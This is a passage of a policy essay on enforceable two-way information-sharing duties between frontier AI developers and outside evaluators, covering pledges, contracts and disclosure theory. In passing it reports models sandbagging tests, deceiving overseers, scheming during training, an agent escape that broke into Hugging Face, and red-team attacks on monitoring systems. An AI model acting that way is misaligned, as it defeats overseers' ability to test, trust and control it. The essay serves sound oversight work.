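# Enforcing two-way information-sharing duties between AI developers and third-party evaluators

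## What developers and outside evaluators need from each other

Third-party evaluation of artificial intelligence is the testing of an AI system, or the examination of the company that builds it, by an outside organisation, the evaluator. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because ordinary users cannot tell from chatting with such a model whether it could help someone attack a computer network or make a pathogen. The developer, the company that trains the model, holds most of the relevant facts. Before it can rely on the verdict, however, it needs to learn from the evaluator how the tests worked, what they found, who funds the evaluator and whether the evaluator's computers are secure. An information-sharing duty is an obligation to give the other side specified information of this kind, on request or unprompted. The duties are reciprocal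 when each side owes one to the other.

An evaluator is an auditor only when it checks claims or conduct against a set standard, though people often use the two words interchangeably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines its subject as the verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and the evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, by third parties with deep and secure access to non-public information. For example, a team that measures how well a model plans a laboratory procedure is evaluating the model, and it becomes an auditor if it also checks whether the developer followed its own published safety policy.

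### The parties

The most relevant developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Many evaluators are non-profits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) assesses the capabilities and risks of frontier models, SecureBio tests what models know about dangerous biology, and Redwood Research works on the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. Commercial evaluators range from start-ups such as Vals AI, which builds industry-specific benchmarks, to Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Governments also have testing bodies, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Department of Commerce and was originally called the AI Safety Institute.

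The private evaluators are tiny compared with the companies they examine. CNBC (2026) reported in October that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands and have raised tens of billions of dollars. But the evaluators' funding grew quickly in 2026. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its main workstreams could use about $5 million in 2026. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, against total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The last two figures are not fully comparable, since donors may pay out a commitment over several years. Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August.

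Some tests are expensive to run. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator said that responsible testing with serious, unpublished software flaws would require his team to buy information about them on the exploit market, where a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

Funding arrangements for outside evaluations vary. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models; some decline, and no payment depends on the result. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as companies that have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers measure model use. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, but has said publicly that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government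 sources.

### Five kinds of engagement

An engagement is one agreed piece of work by an evaluator at a developer, with its own scope, access and dates. Five kinds are common, and they differ in how much the evaluator's conclusion depends on things only the developer can supply.

Testing a released product requires the least cooperation. Anyone with an account can do it, often with no agreement beyond the terms of service. Brundage and colleagues observe that most third-party assessment still relies on public products and information. The evaluator uses the same version of the model as customers do, with every safeguard switched on.

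Outside evaluators can test a model before release only if the developer gives them access. Before GPT-5's launch in 2025, OpenAI gave outside teams early checkpoints (saved versions of a model in development), some of its own evaluation results and, where needed, a setting under which it kept no record of the testers' data. The teams then used their own methods to test, among other things, whether the model could work alone on long tasks, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks.

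The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, distinguishes three ways for an evaluator to review a developer's own methods. Replication means rerunning key tests, which requires a near-identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules. In a methodology review, the evaluator checks whether a test measures what it is meant to measure; a quiz on pathogens, for instance, may only measure knowledge of general microbiology. In a holistic review, the evaluator examines the reasoning that leads from the results to the decision to release, and so also needs the thresholds and acceptance criteria behind that decision.

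OpenAI chose methodology review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. OpenAI worried that a malicious user might retrain the model to a dangerous level of skill in biology or hacking, so it tried this itself. Since few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment, OpenAI spent several weeks sharing records of test runs and details of the retraining with outside assessors. It changed the final procedure in response to their comments and gave reasons for the recommendations it turned down. The Forum concedes that a reviewer of designs cannot catch errors that appear only when the tests run.

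Embedded assessment puts the evaluator's staff inside the company. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. OpenAI instead gives assessors the access their evaluation requires. Its list of possible resources, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers.

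Incident investigation comes last in this order because the evaluator is trying to establish what has already happened. Since the evaluator cannot repeat the event as it would a test, it cannot replace a log that the developer has lost or withheld, however skilled it is with the model. The leading case is from August 2026, when two METR employees and a contractor examined how OpenAI's models had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

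The order reflects the degree of dependence and is a poor guide to how much the evaluator sees. An evaluator embedded in a company for a narrow project may learn less about it than one given generous access to review its methods.

### What the developer holds

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a report that includes evaluation results. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that these reports can give little detail about how the developer reached those results. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely lets a reader establish the precise conditions of a test, whether its conclusions hold more generally, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding.

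Publishing more would close only part of the gap. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors and some, such as facts about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It proposes letting evaluators see this material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. That is a sensible division of labour, but it makes the public dependent on what the evaluator saw.

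What the evaluator needs falls under five heads: model versions, facts about training, internal results, details of safeguards, and staff time.

An evaluator may need more than one version of a model to learn what it can do. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse questions about making pathogens. An evaluator asks it a hundred such questions, and it refuses them all. The evaluator has measured how often the model refuses but has learned almost nothing about whether it knows the answers. What the model knows matters because a user may find a phrasing that gets past the refusals, and anyone who holds the weights may be able to train them away. So the evaluator also needs a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer any request. With both versions, it can report what the model is able to do and how much of that the safeguards block. OpenAI has given testers in biology and cybersecurity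 versions of its models with and without safeguards for this reason.

A model may also do badly on purpose when it detects a test, which is called sandbagging. Its answers then look just like those of a weak model. OpenAI therefore let several organisations read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer, because the deception might not show up anywhere else.

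Missing information weakens reassuring findings most, and those are the findings a developer would most like to cite. If an evaluator gets a model to write a working attack on a computer system, that finding holds even if the evaluator lacked other information. A finding that the model cannot do so is only as reliable as the evaluator's knowledge of which version it tested, with which safeguards, and after what training. For the purposes of a duty to share, information is material when it could change the evaluator's conclusion or the confidence placed in it.

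Information about training is relevant to the same problem. If the answers to a test were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory more than skill. ITPro reported that Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that studies whether models covertly work against their developers, will have access to training data as part of its embedded work at OpenAI.

Evaluators can use a developer's internal results to decide where to look and to learn what the developer already suspects. The outside teams that tested GPT-5 received what OpenAI called "select" results, chosen by OpenAI. An evaluator in that position has to guess at what it wasn't shown.

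To test a safeguard, evaluators need more detail about it than a public description provides. For example, in March 2026 METR published the results of an exercise in which it looked for weaknesses by attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company.

Staff time is harder to specify than a file but probably as valuable, since an engineer can explain which of two conflicting documents is out of date. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

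### What the evaluator holds

Developers also need information from evaluators, though this gets less attention. Evaluators need to share their methods, test requirements, results, conflicts of interest, and any security incidents.

A result is easy to misread without its method. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, rates models on tasks whose difficulty is scored by how long people took to complete them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) repeats MIT Technology Review's remark that readers often misinterpreted the original chart because the measure is complicated. The update added tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on them. A developer that uses a time horizon to plan its safeguards needs to know which kinds of task were used to measure it.

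Evaluators have to tell the developer what they require before the work starts. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard on the minimum conditions for an evaluation. Under this standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reported, citing SecureBio's disclosure, that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model in September 2026, and reduced the scope of its assessment.

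In return for cooperating, the developer gets the evaluator's results, which can include much more than the evaluator publishes. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed non-public evidence, then wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose in the public version, but they had no editorial control over the rest of it.

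Conflicts of interest affect how much weight an evaluator's verdict deserves. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies. By contrast, NPR found that neither Accenture's nor Anthropic's press release about their embedded evaluation mentioned that another part of Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists subtler ties: equity that an evaluator's staff still hold from a former employer, or the hope of a job at the company under review.

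Security incidents concern the developer most directly, because secrets can leak from an evaluator with deep access. METR (2026) disclosed two in August. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information and counted both incidents as near-misses. It published this account about five months after the theft. METR may have told the developers sooner, and a reciprocal duty would settle when an evaluator has to do so.

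### From early tests to embedded staff

The practice is only a few years old. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations, and founded the group that became METR. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* describes METR's early work with OpenAI and Anthropic and its separation from its parent organisation, the Alignment Research Center, in December 2023. OpenAI says it has supported independent testing before release since it launched GPT-4 in March 2023.

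Governments became involved in 2024, when leading developers pledged at the AI summit in Seoul to support outside evaluation of their models. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. In November, the US institute and its UK counterpart released their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In February 2025, the US institute authorised a company, Scale AI, to assess models on its behalf for the first time, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. All of these arrangements were voluntary, and nearly all concerned models at or near release.

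Evaluators then began to examine developers' reasoning as well as their models. METR published a review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, and two more by May 2026. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing. The usual practice of testing models just before release had also started to look too late, because a developer may use a model internally long before selling it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Axios in July, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". On that view, evaluators have to be present while the developer is still training the model.

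The attack on Hugging Face that same month supported his point more strongly than any argument had. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI soon promised the same. METR's team had started at Anthropic by 15 October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a research non-profit) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the inner workings of models) as the first assessors to work inside OpenAI.

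Early in November, METR also released a study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Testing a released product could not have produced that estimate. Newsroom America described the published version as heavily redacted, so outsiders cannot see all of the evidence for the estimate.

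## What makes a duty to share enforceable, and how the pledges of 2026 measure up

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI arranged for outside evaluators to work inside their companies, largely because their chief executives had publicly promised to allow it. A public promise can change what a company does without binding it. A duty to share information is enforceable when breaking it would be worse for the company than complying, so that the company complies even when it would rather not.

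### Three meanings of "reciprocal"

In its weakest sense, "reciprocal" means only that each side owes the other something. OpenAI accepted such duties in principle in September. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, it said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing and disclose methods and conflicts of interest. It also said that assessors should control their findings and that developers should be able to protect sensitive information.

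"Reciprocal" can also mean that one side has to perform only if the other does. Anthropic's arrangement with METR works partly this way. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that, in return for access, METR's team accepted binding agreements and works in isolation, so that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. Evaluators can also set conditions, such as refusing to vouch for a model if they haven't received the training data they need.

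But the evaluator's duties shouldn't depend entirely on whether the developer meets its own. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can help someone make a pathogen, and the developer has withheld a document it owed. If that breach freed the evaluator from reporting the finding, developers could suppress bad findings by breaking their agreements. So the evaluator should be free to withhold reassurance, but it should still report dangers and tell the developer about any theft of the developer's secrets.

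In the strictest sense of a two-way duty, both sides owe the same thing, as when two governments exchange matching inventories of their missiles. This doesn't fit developers and evaluators, because they hold different things. METR has no frontier model or training data to disclose, and OpenAI needs an account of METR's methods, funding and security. A rule of equal disclosure would either require evaluators to disclose things they don't have or let a developer share only as much as a small non-profit could match.

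### Five conditions

A duty can run in both directions and still be impossible to enforce. Five conditions have to hold:

1. The terms are definite: both sides can tell what each owes and by when.
2. A breach is observable: the other party can notice it.
3. A breach is verifiable: the other party can prove it to a court, a regulator or another outsider.
4. Someone has standing, the recognised right to complain.
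5. A sanction exists, and whoever holds it would use it.

A failure on one condition can cancel out success on the others, because the probabilities multiply. Let *G* be what a developer gains by withholding a piece of information, and *S* what the sanction would cost it. Let *n* be the chance that the evaluator notices, *p* the chance that it can prove what it noticed, and *c* the chance that someone with standing then complains and obtains the sanction. Withholding is a losing bet only if

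*n* × *p* × *c* × *S* > *G*.

Suppose an evaluator would notice half of all failures to share and could prove 40 per cent of those, and that someone would successfully pursue a quarter of the provable ones. Only 5 per cent of failures would lead to a sanction, so the sanction would have to exceed 20 times the developer's gain to deter it. A fine that looks large on paper may therefore deter very little. The formula leaves out the developer's own reasons to share, such as wanting to hear about flaws before its customers do. Indefinite terms lower *p*, because nobody can prove that a company broke a duty without being able to say what the duty was.

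Standing, the right to sue, is a particular problem for public promises. The parties to a contract can sue each other over it, but a chief executive's promise to the public usually doesn't create a contract. The people a dangerous model might harm are seldom parties to any agreement, although a statute can let a regulator act for them.

Evaluators may also hesitate to use sanctions such as stopping work or criticising the developer in public, because doing so could lose them future access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the company Humane Intelligence and is a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood similarly acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped some of their judgement calls in their report on the Hugging Face attack.

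### Noticing a breach and proving it

Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies what agreements can make people do, distinguishes between what the parties know and what they can prove. A restaurant owner, for example, may see that the chef has become careless but would struggle to prove it to a judge. The owner probably can't win damages, but can decline to renew the chef's contract.

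Evaluations raise the same difficulty. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided: the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought, a setup guide for the software that runs it, and updated answers to a questionnaire about key claims. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had fallen short on one of these items.

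If the railfree version had never arrived, METR would have noticed on the first day. It could have proved the failure with only the list of agreed items and the emails asking for the missing one.

A misleading answer to the questionnaire would have been harder to deal with. If OpenAI had written that it monitored all internal use of the model, and an engineer had later mentioned an unmonitored project to METR, METR would have had good reason to think the answer was false. But the breach would have been observable without being verifiable, because the proof would have been in OpenAI's logs and the engineer might not have repeated the remark to an outsider.

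METR might not have noticed if OpenAI had given it access to a slightly earlier version of the model under the final version's name, because the weights stay on OpenAI's computers. Someone at OpenAI would have known, which is one reason evaluators care so much about talking to staff. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the information that evaluators receive about models as limited and often unverifiable.

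Confidentiality makes proof even harder. METR did this evaluation under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the published account. Such agreements can keep evidence from journalists, customers and other researchers, whose disapproval may be the only sanction available, though they don't usually keep it from a court.

Fines and damages require proof of a breach, but an evaluator can still respond to a breach it can't prove. It can ask again, stop work, or report a scope limitation, which is a restriction on what it could examine that weakens or prevents its conclusion. During the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers flagged gaps in the transcripts they had received, and a more complete set arrived on their last visit.

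The two sides can make breaches easier to prove by putting requests in writing, logging the date of each delivery and recording a digital fingerprint of the version under test. The developer can also provide attestations, which are formal statements that something is true. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, quotes Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, under which Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Although this restricts Apollo, a false attestation would be much easier to prove than a false casual remark by an engineer.

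### The September pledges

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. His first step was for each developer to give outside evaluators what The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarised as "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic took on this step alone. The evaluators would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they were trained. Amodei wrote that they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

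Altman replied on X, where he endorsed employee-like access for independent evaluators and promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

The key term in both pledges, "employee-like access", is less definite than it sounds, because a researcher, a recruiter and a lawyer at the same company see very different things. METR proposed a better standard in October: for experiments on unreleased models, evaluators should ideally have access comparable to that of "an employee studying similar questions". Under that standard, an outsider could at least ask what such an employee can open. As reported, neither pledge came with a starting date.

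The pledges do better on observability. The companies announce their evaluators and many of the terms, so anyone can compare those terms with the promise, as many people did in November. But neither pledge gives any specific party a right to complain, and the only sanction for breaking either is embarrassment. Amodei presented voluntary standards as something to pursue alongside regulation because passing laws takes time. In November, he then proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

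### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each company promised four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, outside assessment, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies' promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator to carry out independent assessments" of whether their controls operate as intended.

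None of the four commitments specifies what the evaluator may see. The only information sharing the Accord expressly provides for is from the evaluator to the company, through reports to the board committee. A company could arguably comply by hiring a firm, showing it a summary of the safeguards and sending the firm's report to its board. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice how limited the review had been.

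The signatories may yet make the terms more definite. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that they specified no common testing method or government-appointed auditor, but agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

The commitments are voluntary and have no formal enforcement mechanism, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Trump has called the Accord "morally binding". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) treats it as a light regulatory approach and quotes his term for it, "self-policing". The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

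Still, the Accord had some effect. OpenAI cited its commitments under the Accord when it announced its embedded assessors in November.

### AEF-1 and the evaluators' letter

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, addresses access much more directly. Charnock and colleagues quote its aim of setting "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". They object that the standard doesn't specify when an evaluator needs each kind of access. A developer and an evaluator could therefore disagree in good faith about what is sufficient, and an outsider would have trouble deciding between them.

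To make such terms more precise, Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels:

- At AL1, the evaluator can only put questions to the model and read its outputs, and receives minimal information about it.
- AL2 adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, along with substantial information.
- AL3 gives full access to the internals, including the ability to retrain the model, and comprehensive information.

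Charnock and colleagues treat time separately, since access before release ranges from none to more than 20 business days. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A contract for AL2 access over 20 business days would be far easier to enforce than one for "sufficient" access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that deeper access increases the risk of leaks and takes up the developer's staff time.

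A shortfall against AEF-1's 20 business days is easy to see, as when SecureBio disclosed that it had five days for GPT-6 Astra. That shortfall may not have been a breach, because AEF-1 treats 20 days as what an evaluation often needs, which leaves room for exceptions. More importantly, a standard that evaluators adopt for themselves puts no duty on a developer unless a contract or a law incorporates it. An evaluator can refuse work that falls below the standard, but the developer can then look for a less demanding evaluator.

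The evaluators' public letter of 18 September also sets out what developers ought to accept, but it does not bind them. More than 100 researchers signed at first, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the number later passed 200. They asked for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. At a minimum, they said, frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and the evaluator should not accept "any form of payment or other reward contingent on the evaluator's findings". They also asked for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

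Outsiders can check ownership and commercial ties more easily than they can judge whether access was sufficient. For example, Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the day the letter appeared, and Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's tools is hard to reconcile with the bar on other significant business. METR does better here, since it says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. But David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

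The requested protection from retaliation affects whether anyone would use a sanction, because an evaluator that expects to lose its access if it complains will probably keep quiet, however good its evidence.

### What Anthropic agreed

Anthropic chose Accenture's Faculty as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promised embedded evaluators access "comparable to an employee's", including the ability to observe models during training and speak directly to employees. Faculty's work includes testing models and safeguards and assessing alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developer intends. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. The deal is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*,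 and Accenture will also work for other developers.

Funding was easier to settle than the duties. Anthropic conceded in September that many details were "still being worked out" and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. In October, it announced three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and the right to publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the highest tier also get employee-like access.

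Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR was the only evaluator in the highest tier in October. SecureBio was in the lowest, although Anthropic had announced it first, a month before METR. SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards. Reuters reported that all of Anthropic's partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access. Talks with Hugging Face had only begun.

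METR's terms are much more definite than Amodei's pledge. They compare the evaluators to specific employees, Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and list what stays off limits. The list includes model architecture because Anthropic fears leaks by evaluators who may also work for its competitors. Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share even this, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR therefore knows what it should receive and can notice if something is missing.

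Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, and concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The difference matters a great deal for enforcement, because METR is there by invitation and lacks a bank examiner's legal powers.

### What OpenAI agreed

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November divide the work among four assessors. Much of the work concerns alignment. METR's part covers a single run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

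| Assessor | Subject | Extent | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, in two stages | In the first stage: selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems, selected researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That one run; a broader assessment of monitoring has only preliminary agreement | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring records from that run |
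| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and relevant results, safety documents, selected researchers |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Some of these terms are quite specific. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting OpenAI's intentions, that strong tests do not elicit such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR can set its own priorities within the run it examines.

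The agreements still fall far short of employee-like access. Amodei described the evaluators he wanted as "permanent", and Altman promised to adopt his approach, but Transluce has six weeks. Apollo has four months, but no starting date had been announced, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

The assessors can't talk freely to staff either. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.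 These limits make breaches harder to notice, because employees who doubt an official answer are often best placed to correct it.

OpenAI also keeps control over who does the work and what they receive. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. It can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". The IP ground is especially broad because much safety-relevant information is also intellectual property. To dispute a refusal, an assessor would have to show that material it had never seen did not deserve protection.

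### Retreat or first phase?

Critics regard this as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and the choice of assessors but argued that the access was "nothing like employee level". He pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first job Amodei had given to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's announcement linked the programme to the Accord but did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that the agreements satisfied the Accord, which is much less demanding than the pledge because it sets no level of access.

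METR had also proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work on its training run was "less expansive" than that proposal. METR had wanted to analyse internal incidents as well. In mid-October it had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which is hard to combine with a list of approved employees.

The sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed and who had worked closely on METR's report on Hugging Face. They argued that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given what Altman had already promised. Mowshowitz says OpenAI ostensibly fired the three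 for inappropriately sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the firings were justified, they could make the remaining staff more cautious about talking to assessors.

OpenAI responds that this is a first phase. It says it developed the protocols with input from the assessors, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. It says it published them to advance discussion of norms the industry has yet to standardise. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Nathan Calvin, who criticised METR's scope as extremely narrow, also considered the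 four projects reasonable collaborations if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

OpenAI is right that there are no settled standards, but this explains only part of the gap. Anthropic had none to follow either when it gave METR much broader access a month earlier. A pilot is a sensible way to start when a leak could be costly, and the four agreements contain more definite duties than Altman's pledge. But the pledge's vagueness protects OpenAI, because without a date by which employee-like access must begin, nobody can prove that a narrow first phase breaks the promise.

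The next steps will be easier to judge, because it will be obvious if they don't happen. OpenAI and Transluce say they intend to carry out a second assessment in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect decisions to release them. METR's broader assessment of monitoring still depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope. If it doesn't go ahead, METR would have little basis for a lawsuit, because judges are generally reluctant to enforce an agreement whose main terms the parties have yet to settle.

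## Asking for evidence one does not know exists

OpenAI has promised Apollo Research and Transluce the test results relevant to their assessments. Neither side is well placed to decide which results are relevant, because the evaluator does not know which records exist, and the developer may not know which of them bear on the evaluator's question.

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model behaves well only when it suspects a test may find few clues in the finished model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that, during training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model stated a suspicion that it was being tested rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent. The paper adds that signs of scheming can grow during training and then stop being visible before release. An evaluator who had only the final version might never think to ask for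 measurements from the middle of training, and the staff who held them might not realise that the evaluator would want them.

### Why the two simplest duties fail

A duty to answer requests is the easiest to enforce, because anyone can compare the request with the reply. But a developer can comply in full and still leave the evaluator unaware of the most important evidence. Suppose an evaluator asks for every incident report about AI agents that escaped their test environments. The developer's engineers dealt with one escape in an afternoon, discussed it in a chat channel and never wrote a report. The developer fulfills its duty by sending all the reports it has, but the evaluator doesn't know to ask for the chat messages.

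A request for "everything relevant to escapes" would cover the messages, but it would leave the developer to decide what is relevant.

Requiring the developer instead to volunteer anything that might matter, without limit, would allow it to disclose too little or too much. A developer that leaves something out can say that it didn't see the connection, which will often be true. A more cautious developer can protect itself by sending everything. If it sends 10,000 documents and one is damaging, it has complied, but an evaluator with five staff and three weeks will probably miss that one. Reading the records is expensive even when nobody is trying to hide anything. AI-assisted analysis of the records from the Hugging Face attack cost roughly $400,000, according to Charnock and colleagues.

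### When silence is bad news

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, people reveal all their unfavourable evidence without being forced to.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has one internal test result, scored from 0 (alarming) to 1 (reassuring), with every score equally likely. The developer can show or hide the result but can't fake it, and wants the evaluator to think as well of the model as possible. The evaluator knows the result exists.

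If all developers kept their scores quiet, the evaluator would assume the average, 0.5. Every developer with a score above 0.5 would then do better to reveal it. Once they had, the evaluator would infer that the silent developers scored between 0 and 0.5, and its estimate for them would fall to 0.25. Developers with scores above 0.25 would then reveal theirs, the estimate would fall to 0.125, and so on until only developers with the worst possible score stayed silent. The evaluator can therefore get developers to disclose their scores without any power to compel them, as long as it treats silence as a sign of a low score.

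In 1985, the accounting scholar Ronald Dye published an important exception, in which the audience doesn't know whether the evidence exists. A developer that never ran the test can't prove that it has no results to share, so a developer with bad results can stay silent and appear to have none.

A simple version of Dye's model shows how much they hide. Let *q* be the probability that the developer holds a result, and suppose it withholds any result below a threshold *t*. After silence, the evaluator has to weigh two explanations. The first, that there is no result, has probability 1 − *q*, and the best guess is then 0.5. The other, that the developer is hiding a result below *t*, has probability *q* × *t*, and the average of such results is *t*/2. The evaluator's estimate is therefore

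[(1 − *q*) × 1/2 + *q* × *t* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *q* × *t*].

A developer whose result is exactly *t* gains nothing by showing it and nothing by hiding it, so this estimate must equal *t*. Rearranging gives *qt*² + 2(1 − *q*)*t* − (1 − *q*) = 0, and the positive solution is

*t* = √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*)).

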